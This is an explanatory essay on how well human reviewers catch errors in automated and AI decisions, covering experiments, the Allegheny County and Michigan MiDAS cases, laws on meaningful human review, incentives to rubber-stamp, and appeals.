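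Goulas and colleagues think that teachers left the harsh AI marks closer to 5 largely because they considered the AI competent. This is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions and gave these ratings after choosing their marks. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

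Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that reviewers were less likely to catch large mistakes than small ones in an experiment with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Switzerland. The students read short profiles of strangers and predicted how well each had done in a maths test. They could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers made the two recommendations almost identical.

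*Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, reports that student participants who could adjust the recommendations were less likely to change those with larger errors, whatever the source, and tended to make smaller adjustments when they did. Their changes made the final predictions less accurate. This is probably because they had only the short profile to go on. A profile that made someone who had done well look weak would mislead both the participants and the model.

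Sometimes the file contains no evidence against the recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With a moderately biased AI, they favoured whichever group the AI favoured.

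Participants followed the AI's preference up to 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Even people who rated the AI poorly shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single choice was clearly wrong, and the discrimination would be visible only in the totals.

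Training in AI does not reliably prevent such errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice for some of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

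### Experts who seemed to resist

Real cases may make people more careful than invented ones. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment during a real admissions cycle at a selective American university. They built two models that predicted the chance of admission about equally well but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, next to each application.

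If officers deferred to the scores, applicants would have been admitted more often when the officer happened to see the higher score. They were admitted only 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result is good evidence against strong deference, but it does not rule out a weaker effect. Only about 4% of the applicants with differing scores got in. The margin of error runs from a small negative effect to a gain of about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The two scores also differed by just one point for almost half of these applicants.

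The officers may have paid little attention to the scores. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but this would have happened even if nobody had read the scores, because the researchers had trained the models to predict admission. An officer who ignores a score avoids its mistakes but also gains nothing from it. The experiment could not measure how well officers detected errors, because admissions decisions have no single right answer.

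*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) provides some contrary evidence on hiring. It compares recruiters' manual searches, AI matching, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The human recruiters produced lists that were fairer to both genders than those from AI alone, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. Recruiters who search a database themselves form their own view of the candidates, while the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had a recommendation to follow.

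### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence that people can catch errors at work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used county records to score the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

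The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

When the tool marked a case as mandatory, staff sent it for investigation 66% of the time, but only 57% of the time when the mark was a mistake. They could therefore tell the wrongly marked cases apart, but only slightly. These two shares give a d′ of about 0.24. The true value is somewhat higher, because the 66% includes the wrongly marked cases.

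Staff were much better at noticing risks that the tool had underestimated. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% if it was not. Social workers who visited the families then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others. So the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

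These staff did use the scores. They investigated 58% of the cases that the tool would have marked as mandatory before its launch, and 71% of such cases afterwards. But they could check a score against what the caller had said and against the county's records, where they could see a family history that the tool had counted as zero. They had also done the job without scores before the launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether staff hired later would do as well.

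In this study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have calculated, whether or not it was right about the child. Most of the miscalculations were small. Staff corrected many individual cases, but the study gives no sign that they identified the fault behind them. They saw only the final score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the data it used, but warn that staff might then have trusted those data and stopped opening the original records.

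### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency made far fewer wrong fraud decisions when staff were involved, but it still made a great many. In October 2013, the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and set penalties. In many cases the computer issued the finding with no human involvement, a practice the agency stopped in August 2015.

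An early state review found that 93% of the automatic findings it examined were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. It covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency later reviewed all the fraud findings from the period that claimants had not appealed, including those in which staff had taken part. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

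| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the investigators, because the agency did not assign cases at random and those it referred to investigators may have been stronger from the start. The table also includes only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. It omits flags that investigators reviewed and dropped, so it can't be used to calculate their detection rate. It shows only that 44% of the findings investigators let through were not upheld in the later review.

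According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They had faced a fraud penalty that the agency could not justify.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, explains why so many were wrong. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages for a quarter over every week in it. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging makes it look as if they earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the eight when they reported having no work.

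This method accounted for about a third of the staff-involved findings the agency had reviewed by then. An investigator who followed it would reach the same wrong answer as the computer, however carefully they read the file. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't, so some of the reversals may reflect missing evidence rather than proof that the claimant was honest.

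Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Since August 2015, trained staff have made every fraud finding, and they contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. The University of Michigan (2024) reported a $20 million settlement for people the system had falsely accused.

### Overruling a correct output

Human review can also make decisions worse. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers correct 60% of the wrong decisions but mistakenly overturn 5% of the right ones. They fix 60 decisions and spoil 45, so errors fall from 100 to 85. If a better system makes only 50 errors, reviewers with the same rates fix 30 decisions and spoil about 48, so errors rise from 50 to about 68.

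In general, if p is the share of outputs that are wrong, D the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and W the share of right outputs that they overturn, review improves accuracy when

p × D > (1 − p) × W

The reviewers in this example help only if more than about 7.7% of outputs are wrong. With the error rates from the strictest face recognition setting, they would help only if more than about 29% of the matches were false. In Michigan, where the agency reversed 85% of the automatic findings, even tossing a coin to decide which findings to keep would have improved accuracy.

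The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. An airport might accept hundreds of needless checks to stop one dangerous person, but refusing benefits to hundreds of honest claimants to stop one fraud would be much harder to defend.

Experts often overrule good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though a radiologist and an AI system may both be reacting to the same shadow on a scan.

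People can discount a system's advice and still rely on it to save effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was. They also put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. Reviewers who often disagree with a system are therefore not necessarily examining cases carefully.

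Judges often overrule software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on this software in *Man and Machine*. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the software's recommendations followed them about 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that courts show little sign of relying too much on the software. They also cite research that found its influence on sentencing in Virginia declined over time.

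Many of the judges' overrides may have been justified. Researchers compared judges' own decisions with the algorithm's recommendations and found that the algorithm made more mistakes and was needlessly harsh more often. If judges had always followed it, they would have demanded cash bail from more people for whom it was unnecessary.

Overrides can reduce discrimination or add to it. Lee and colleagues cite a study of Allegheny County in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the share of calls investigated, and staff's judgement reduced it to 9%. They also cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. An organisation that counts overrides without recording whom they affect could not tell whether they were reducing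 discrimination or adding to it.

### When people add accuracy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. In tasks where participants chose between fixed options, as most case reviewers do, that shortfall was 0.27.

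The average conceals a large difference. Where people alone were better than AI alone, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46. Where AI alone was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with AI alone. Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate this:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
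| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Participants could recognise many birds themselves, so they could tell when the AI had misidentified one. But they were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong about a review.

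Reviewers can still improve on a system without being better than it on average, as long as they are right in enough of the cases where they depart from it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were much less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, though such an address does little to predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court. Extra information helped only the judges who could tell which parts were relevant. With so few judges, the evidence is only suggestive.

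An update to the meta-analysis by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers experiments with generative AI. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, which AI agents found and analysed with only minor human checks. The pattern is much the same as before. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also measured AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

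Both meta-analyses set a slightly unfair standard for combining people with a system, because they compare the combination with whichever of the two did better alone in each experiment. An organisation has to choose before it knows the results, and the higher of two scores is also more likely to have benefited from luck. For an organisation deciding whether to add reviewers to an existing system, the fairer comparison is with that system alone. The first meta-analysis shows that adding reviewers can make results better or worse than the system's own, depending largely on how good the reviewers are at the task.

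How an organisation divides the work may also make a difference. In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person had the final say. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task, too few to show a clear benefit. The 2026 update found better results in experiments that divided the work, whether it compared the pair with the person alone or with the better of the two working alone. This finding is exploratory because the experiments may have differed in other ways. In the example benefits office, software might compare the claim with bank records while a caseworker calls the landlord and asks the claimant about any mismatches.

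## What separates real review from rubber-stamping

Reviewers who can spot a wrong output may still approve it because they have a few seconds for each case, can't open the file, or expect trouble if they disagree. Rubber-stamping means routinely approving outputs without examining them. A low override rate alone can't prove rubber-stamping. Lawmakers have instead tried to define real review by its conditions, such as the reviewer's powers and training.

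### Four legal tests

Suppose a lender does business in the EU, the UK and California. Its model recommends approving or refusing each loan application, and a loan officer clicks "confirm". The officer has no training in the model, can't see the applicant's bank statements and needs a manager's permission to disagree. The lender emails refusals to applicants before the officer sees them.

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The article does not specify what a human must do for a decision to fall outside this restriction. European regulators set out those requirements in guidelines in 2018. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority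 and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case (C-634/21) in which a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. After this ruling, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR simply by putting an employee at the end of the process. The court did not specify how much reliance counts as strong.

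The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, but the data protection regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says reviewers need the discretion to alter the decision, training in the system's logic and limitations, and the relevant data. They must also review every case, not just occasional samples, and do so before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. The loan officer fails these criteria too. The guidance may still change, since ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the final version as forthcoming in mid-November.

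The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An untrained officer clicking "confirm" without looking would probably be enough to meet that test, as long as the click came before the decision took effect.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that assess whether people can repay a loan, even if a person makes the final decision. *Article 14* of the Act mostly concerns design. The supplier must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. *Article 26* separately requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

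The lender would break Article 26 because the officer has neither the training nor the authority. The missing bank statements and the late review are less clearly breaches of either article. Neither mentions access to the applicant's file, and a check before each decision is compulsory only for some uses of biometric identification. If a trained officer with full authority still clicked without looking, the lender might not be in breach, because the articles focus on what overseers are able to do.

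These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervision were running late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

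California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover private companies' decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

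| | Authority | Competence | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with the 2018 guidelines | Can change the decision | Competent to change it | Considers all relevant data | Takes part in the decision |
| UK Act, with the ICO's draft guidance | Has discretion to alter the decision | Trained in the system's logic, limitations and risks | Considers the data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision is applied |
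| AI Act | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | Has the necessary competence and training | Can interpret the output | While the system is in use |
| California | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Takes part in the decision |

The consequences of failing also differ. In the EU, the lender's refusals may be unlawful. In California, the lender must notify applicants in advance, explain decisions on request and in many cases let people opt out. In the UK, it may automate most decisions openly if it informs applicants and lets them comment, contest the result and ask for a human. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The ICO describes the British change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside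 Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

Everywhere except under the AI Act, the reviewer's involvement determines whether the special rules apply. That gives a lender a reason to describe weak review as meaningful. The new British law weakens that reason for most decisions, but it also makes it easier for the lender to do without a loan officer. EU law may change too, because member states agreed their position on simplifying data protection rules in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

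In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority treated these decisions as fully automated, so the fine, which Uber has appealed, gives little guidance on how much human review is enough.

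Weak review seems to be common among employers. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about hiring software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight. The employers were not a random sample, so we can't tell from this finding how widespread the problem is.

### The arithmetic of time

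None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, but a reviewer can't consider all the relevant data in a few seconds. If an organisation makes 10,000 automated decisions a day and wants a person to spend five minutes on each, the reviews will take about 833 hours a day. The organisation would need about 119 reviewers, each working seven hours a day.

| Time per decision | Total hours a day | Reviewers needed |
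|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 3.3 | Half of one |
| 30 seconds | 83 | 12 |
| 5 minutes | 833 | 119 |
| 20 minutes | 3,333 | 476 |

Even 119 reviewers would be too few, because they would have no time for breaks, training or illness. If decisions arrive every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, the organisation needs almost 200 people.

A review board can calculate how much time reviewers have for each decision from the number of decisions and the number of staff hours, without opening any files. If an organisation says that ten people review all 10,000 decisions in a seven-hour day, they have about 25 seconds for each. That is enough time to read 100 words at a normal speed of 240 words a minute.

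The best-known case of very fast review comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system, which checked each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the treatment justified. When the claim didn't match, a Cigna doctor signed the refusal. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 at a time.

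At 1.2 seconds each, one person could review 300,000 refusals in 100 hours, or about three weeks' work. Spending five minutes on each would have kept more than 80 doctors busy full time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI, checked the codes for common, low-cost procedures, and helped the company pay doctors faster. It also said the check took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care, and that doctors and patients could resubmit or appeal.

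The reply is partly reasonable. A doctor adds little to a comparison of two codes, and paying matching claims automatically is good for everyone. But a patient whose claim Cigna refuses may have to pay for the treatment, and the doctor's signature served no medical purpose if the comparison of codes was enough to justify the refusal. A doctor who had opened the medical record might have found a good reason for a test that wasn't on the list, but nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds.

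### Incentives to agree

Even reviewers with enough time may find it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. The UK Home Office uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), that recommends what officials should do about people facing removal from the country. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about it under freedom of information law. According to the Guardian's 2024 report on them, an official who rejects a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes giving the reason. An official who accepts one clicks a button and confirms that other records are up to date.

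The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based tool for managing work and says that officials review every recommendation. The documents describe how the screens work and show that disagreeing with a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. They don't include how often officials disagree or how long they take, so they can't prove that anyone is rubber-stamping.

The extra time it takes to override a flag matters most when staff have a target. Suppose the benefits office expects each caseworker to finish 80 flagged claims in a seven-hour day. Agreeing with a flag takes three minutes, while overriding it takes 15, including the written reasons. A caseworker can therefore override at most 15 flags a day and still meet the target. Yet about three-quarters of the office's flags are wrong, so the caseworker should override about 60.

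The office should keep asking for reasons for overrides, because they help it find faults in the model. It could also ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals, so that agreeing isn't always quicker. If it asked every time, staff would probably paste in the same sentence. The office could also leave overrides out of the target or allow more time for them.

Some performance targets reward reviewers for agreeing with an algorithm. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide and did not determine coverage. But for an employee with that target, any substantial disagreement with the algorithm counts as poor performance.

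Fear of blame can also discourage overrides. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that people may not override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. A caseworker who refuses an honest claimant can point to the score, but one who pays a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent has to answer for the mistake alone. In 2019 the ICO was already asking organisations to make sure reviewers were confident they would not be penalised for overriding, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

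Reviewers can be blamed even when they follow the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people with little control over an automated system can be held responsible when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

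In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and was at fault, but the job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help, and federal investigators also criticised Uber's poor safety culture. A caseworker who approves hundreds of mostly correct outputs a day has a similarly monotonous job, and the organisation can name the caseworker as responsible when one of those outputs turns out to be wrong.

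### Explanations and warnings

Many proposals try to make reviewers more critical without giving them more time. One is to have the system explain its output. Vicente and Matute (2026) note in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that earlier research on this is discouraging. Some studies found that explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice, and others found the opposite. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

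Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, which was not a significant improvement over seeing the predictions alone. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease, a clue that the model was wrong, but this rarely helped the clinicians.

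Explanations are likely to help more when a reviewer can check them quickly. If the lender's model gives "income fell by 40%" as its reason for refusing a loan, the loan officer can compare this with the payslips. If it gives "unusual spending pattern", the officer has little to check and may just find the refusal more convincing.

Warnings take even less effort. Vicente and Matute tested them in three experiments with a total of 616 participants, who classified images of tissue from invented patients as healthy or diseased based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. In most groups, participants classified 60 images with suggestions from a supposed AI system that always made the same kind of mistake. They then classified 25 more without help, which showed whether they had picked up the bias.

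In the first experiment, one group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third received no figure. The first two statements are equivalent, but participants who heard the error rate were less likely to follow wrong suggestions or adopt the AI's bias. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also made participants less likely to adopt the bias.

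The third experiment added a group of 78 people who worked without the AI from the start. The warning again gave some protection, but participants with the AI's help still made more errors than those who worked alone. For a task that people can do well themselves, the warning therefore undid only part of the harm from bad advice.

An organisation could apply these results immediately by telling staff a model's error rate instead of its accuracy. The effect may not last, however. Participants read the warning shortly before a brief task, while a caseworker might see the same message every morning for years and stop noticing it. The organisation should also check whether the warning makes staff reject more correct outputs, as people who simply distrust a system will do.

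### Judging the case first

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the output. Agudo and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this order in two experiments in which participants judged the guilt of invented defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. In an earlier experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Participants also liked these arrangements least, so an office that introduces one should expect complaints.

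The method also creates a record of what reviewers think without the system. If a loan officer's first judgement differs from the model's on 200 applications and the officer switches to the model's answer in 198 of them, a manager can see how much influence the model has. Ordinary records of approvals and overrides would show only the two remaining disagreements.

It also takes longer, because the officer has to read the whole application even when the model's answer is obvious. The first judgement may also be less independent than it looks. Vicente and Matute's participants tended to repeat the AI's mistakes even after they stopped receiving its suggestions. A caseworker who has followed a biased model for two years may likewise repeat its mistakes without seeing the score. An office could check for this by comparing the first judgements of long-serving staff with those of people who have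 never used the model.

### Training and second reviewers

All four legal tests require some competence, but competent people still defer to automated suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%, so experience helped, but wrong suggestions still misled the experts in more than half of the cases.

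A training course can't provide years of practice, but it can teach reviewers facts they would otherwise lack, such as which data the model never receives. Staff who don't know these facts have little chance of noticing the errors that follow. There is less reason to expect a general lesson about automation bias to prevent it. The physicians in the trial described earlier did worse with faulty advice from ChatGPT even after 20 hours of training in AI.

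A second reviewer seems a stronger safeguard. The AI Act will require at least two competent people to separately confirm some biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although mistaken identity can have especially serious consequences in these areas.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independent the two reviewers are. At the strictest setting in the face recognition study by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted 21% of false matches. If two such people made their mistakes independently, both would accept only 4.4% of them (0.21 × 0.21). The actual figure would be higher, because two faces that look alike to one person usually look alike to another. Requiring both reviewers to agree would also reject more true matches. Each volunteer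 recognised 67% of these, so on the same assumption both would confirm only 45%.

Reviewers are even less independent when they know each other's answers, as with the Greek teachers who saw a supposed colleague's mark. A second reviewer also can't correct a mistake that both have learned. In Michigan, two investigators who both averaged wages over the quarter would have agreed with each other and with the computer. A second reviewer is more useful if they haven't seen the first answer and use different evidence, for example by calling the employer while the first reads the file.

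### Giving people only some of the cases

All these remedies have a person review every case. An organisation could instead let the system decide some cases alone and save its reviewers' time for the rest. Agarwal and colleagues worked out how to divide the cases in their fact-checking experiment, where online participants judged whether statements were true and the AI, GPT-4o, gave a probability for each.

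Their method requires calibrated probabilities, which means that of all the statements to which the AI gives a 90% chance of being true, about 90% are true. If x is that probability, the AI alone will be right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers then measured V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the probability x. People should get the case when

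V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

Suppose that when people see a 95% probability that the AI is right, their own decisions are right 90% of the time (an invented figure). Letting the AI decide those cases would be better. If they are right 70% of the time when the probability shown is 60%, they should decide those cases themselves.

In the experiment, people did worse than the AI when it was confident and better when it was unsure. Their reduced effort on confident predictions only slightly lowered the quality of their own information, and overconfidence in that information was the larger problem. Agarwal and colleagues then tested five arrangements on a new set of decisions:

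| Who decides | What people see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | Most accurate |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No AI prediction | No detectable difference from the first |
| People always | The AI's probability | Best without automation |
| People always | One of only three possible probabilities | No detectable difference from the third |
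| People always | No AI prediction | Significantly worse than the third |

The first two rows suggest that most of the benefit came from dividing the cases well. Once the AI had handled the cases where its confidence was high, its advice on the rest added almost nothing. An organisation could therefore hide the AI's output from reviewers in the uncertain cases, so that they couldn't defer to it, while losing little accuracy. Asking people for their own judgement first and then combining it with the AI's would also have improved very little on the best arrangement.

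The method predicted the accuracy of all five arrangements to within 1.6 percentage points, which is strong support for it in this task. However, the participants were untrained and the statements had settled answers. An organisation would have to measure V(x) for its own staff and check that its model's probabilities are calibrated. Yorke's experiment is a reason for caution, because changing the prompt removed nearly all of the human review.

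A better model also leaves less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues used their earlier data to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though much smaller than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Nobody repeated the experiment with the new model, and the estimate covers only this fact-checking task. A caseworker who can phone a landlord may continue to add accuracy for longer as models improve.

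Dividing the cases this way creates a legal difficulty, because the decisions the system makes alone are solely automated, however accurate they are. A European lender would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 to refuse loans this way, and a British lender would have to offer the safeguards in the new Act. The method also treats all mistakes as equal unless the designer weights some more heavily.

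An organisation can avoid part of this difficulty by automating only the decisions that favour the applicant. The example benefits office already pays the 9,350 unflagged claims automatically, and about 99.6% of those decisions are right. Caseworkers review the other 650. Paying all of those would be right about 75% of the time, so caseworkers improve accuracy if they are right more often than that. At five minutes each, the 650 claims take about 54 hours, or a day's work for eight people instead of the 119 needed to review every claim. The ICO's draft guidance would also treat the automatic payments as automated decisions, with the same right to contest them, though few claimants who are paid will use it.

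## What appeals correct and what they leave in place

Even if caseworkers review every flagged claim, the example benefits office will refuse some honest people, and nobody will look at their cases again unless they appeal.

### From notice to remedy

Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims and 200 of the refusals are wrong. If 10% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 16 errors and leave 184 in place. The table shows where the other wrongly refused claimants might drop out, again with invented figures.

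| Step | Wrongly refused claimants left | Who has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| The office refuses the claim | 200 | |
| The claimant gets a notice | 160 | People who have moved, or don't know they can appeal |
| The claimant reads the reasons | 80 | People who can't tell what the office got wrong |
| The claimant appeals before the deadline | 20 | People who are ill, discouraged or missing documents |
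| A new decision-maker reconsiders | 16 | People whose evidence doesn't convince the decision-maker |
| The office pays | 16 | Nobody, though the money may come too late |

Most uncorrected errors are in cases that no one reconsiders. If appeal officers made no mistakes, they would correct only four more errors, while doubling the number of wrongly refused people who appeal would correct 16 more.

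Many people don't know that they can appeal. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), a brief by the US health research organisation KFF, cites a 2023 survey in which only 40% of respondents believed they had the right to take an insurer's refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Another 51% were unsure.

A vague reason is almost as bad as no notice, because a claimant who reads "we could not verify your circumstances" doesn't know whether to send a payslip or a tenancy agreement. They have to find out before the deadline. American patients generally have 180 days to appeal to their insurer. A British benefit claimant normally has one month to ask for a mandatory reconsideration, which is short for someone who needs records from a former employer.

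The new decision-maker may be a colleague of the first one who follows the same guidance, or an outsider. An outsider is more independent but has to get the file from the organisation, which may not provide it. Appeals Centre Europe is a body in Dublin that handles disputes between social media users and platforms under EU law. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content the centre needs to review their decisions.

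Winning an appeal doesn't always undo the harm. A back payment won't reverse an eviction, and a patient who wins may still have waited weeks for treatment. The remedy may also leave the cause of the error in place. If an office pays a claim but keeps the wrong address in its database, the model may flag the same person again next year.

### Appeals against US health insurers

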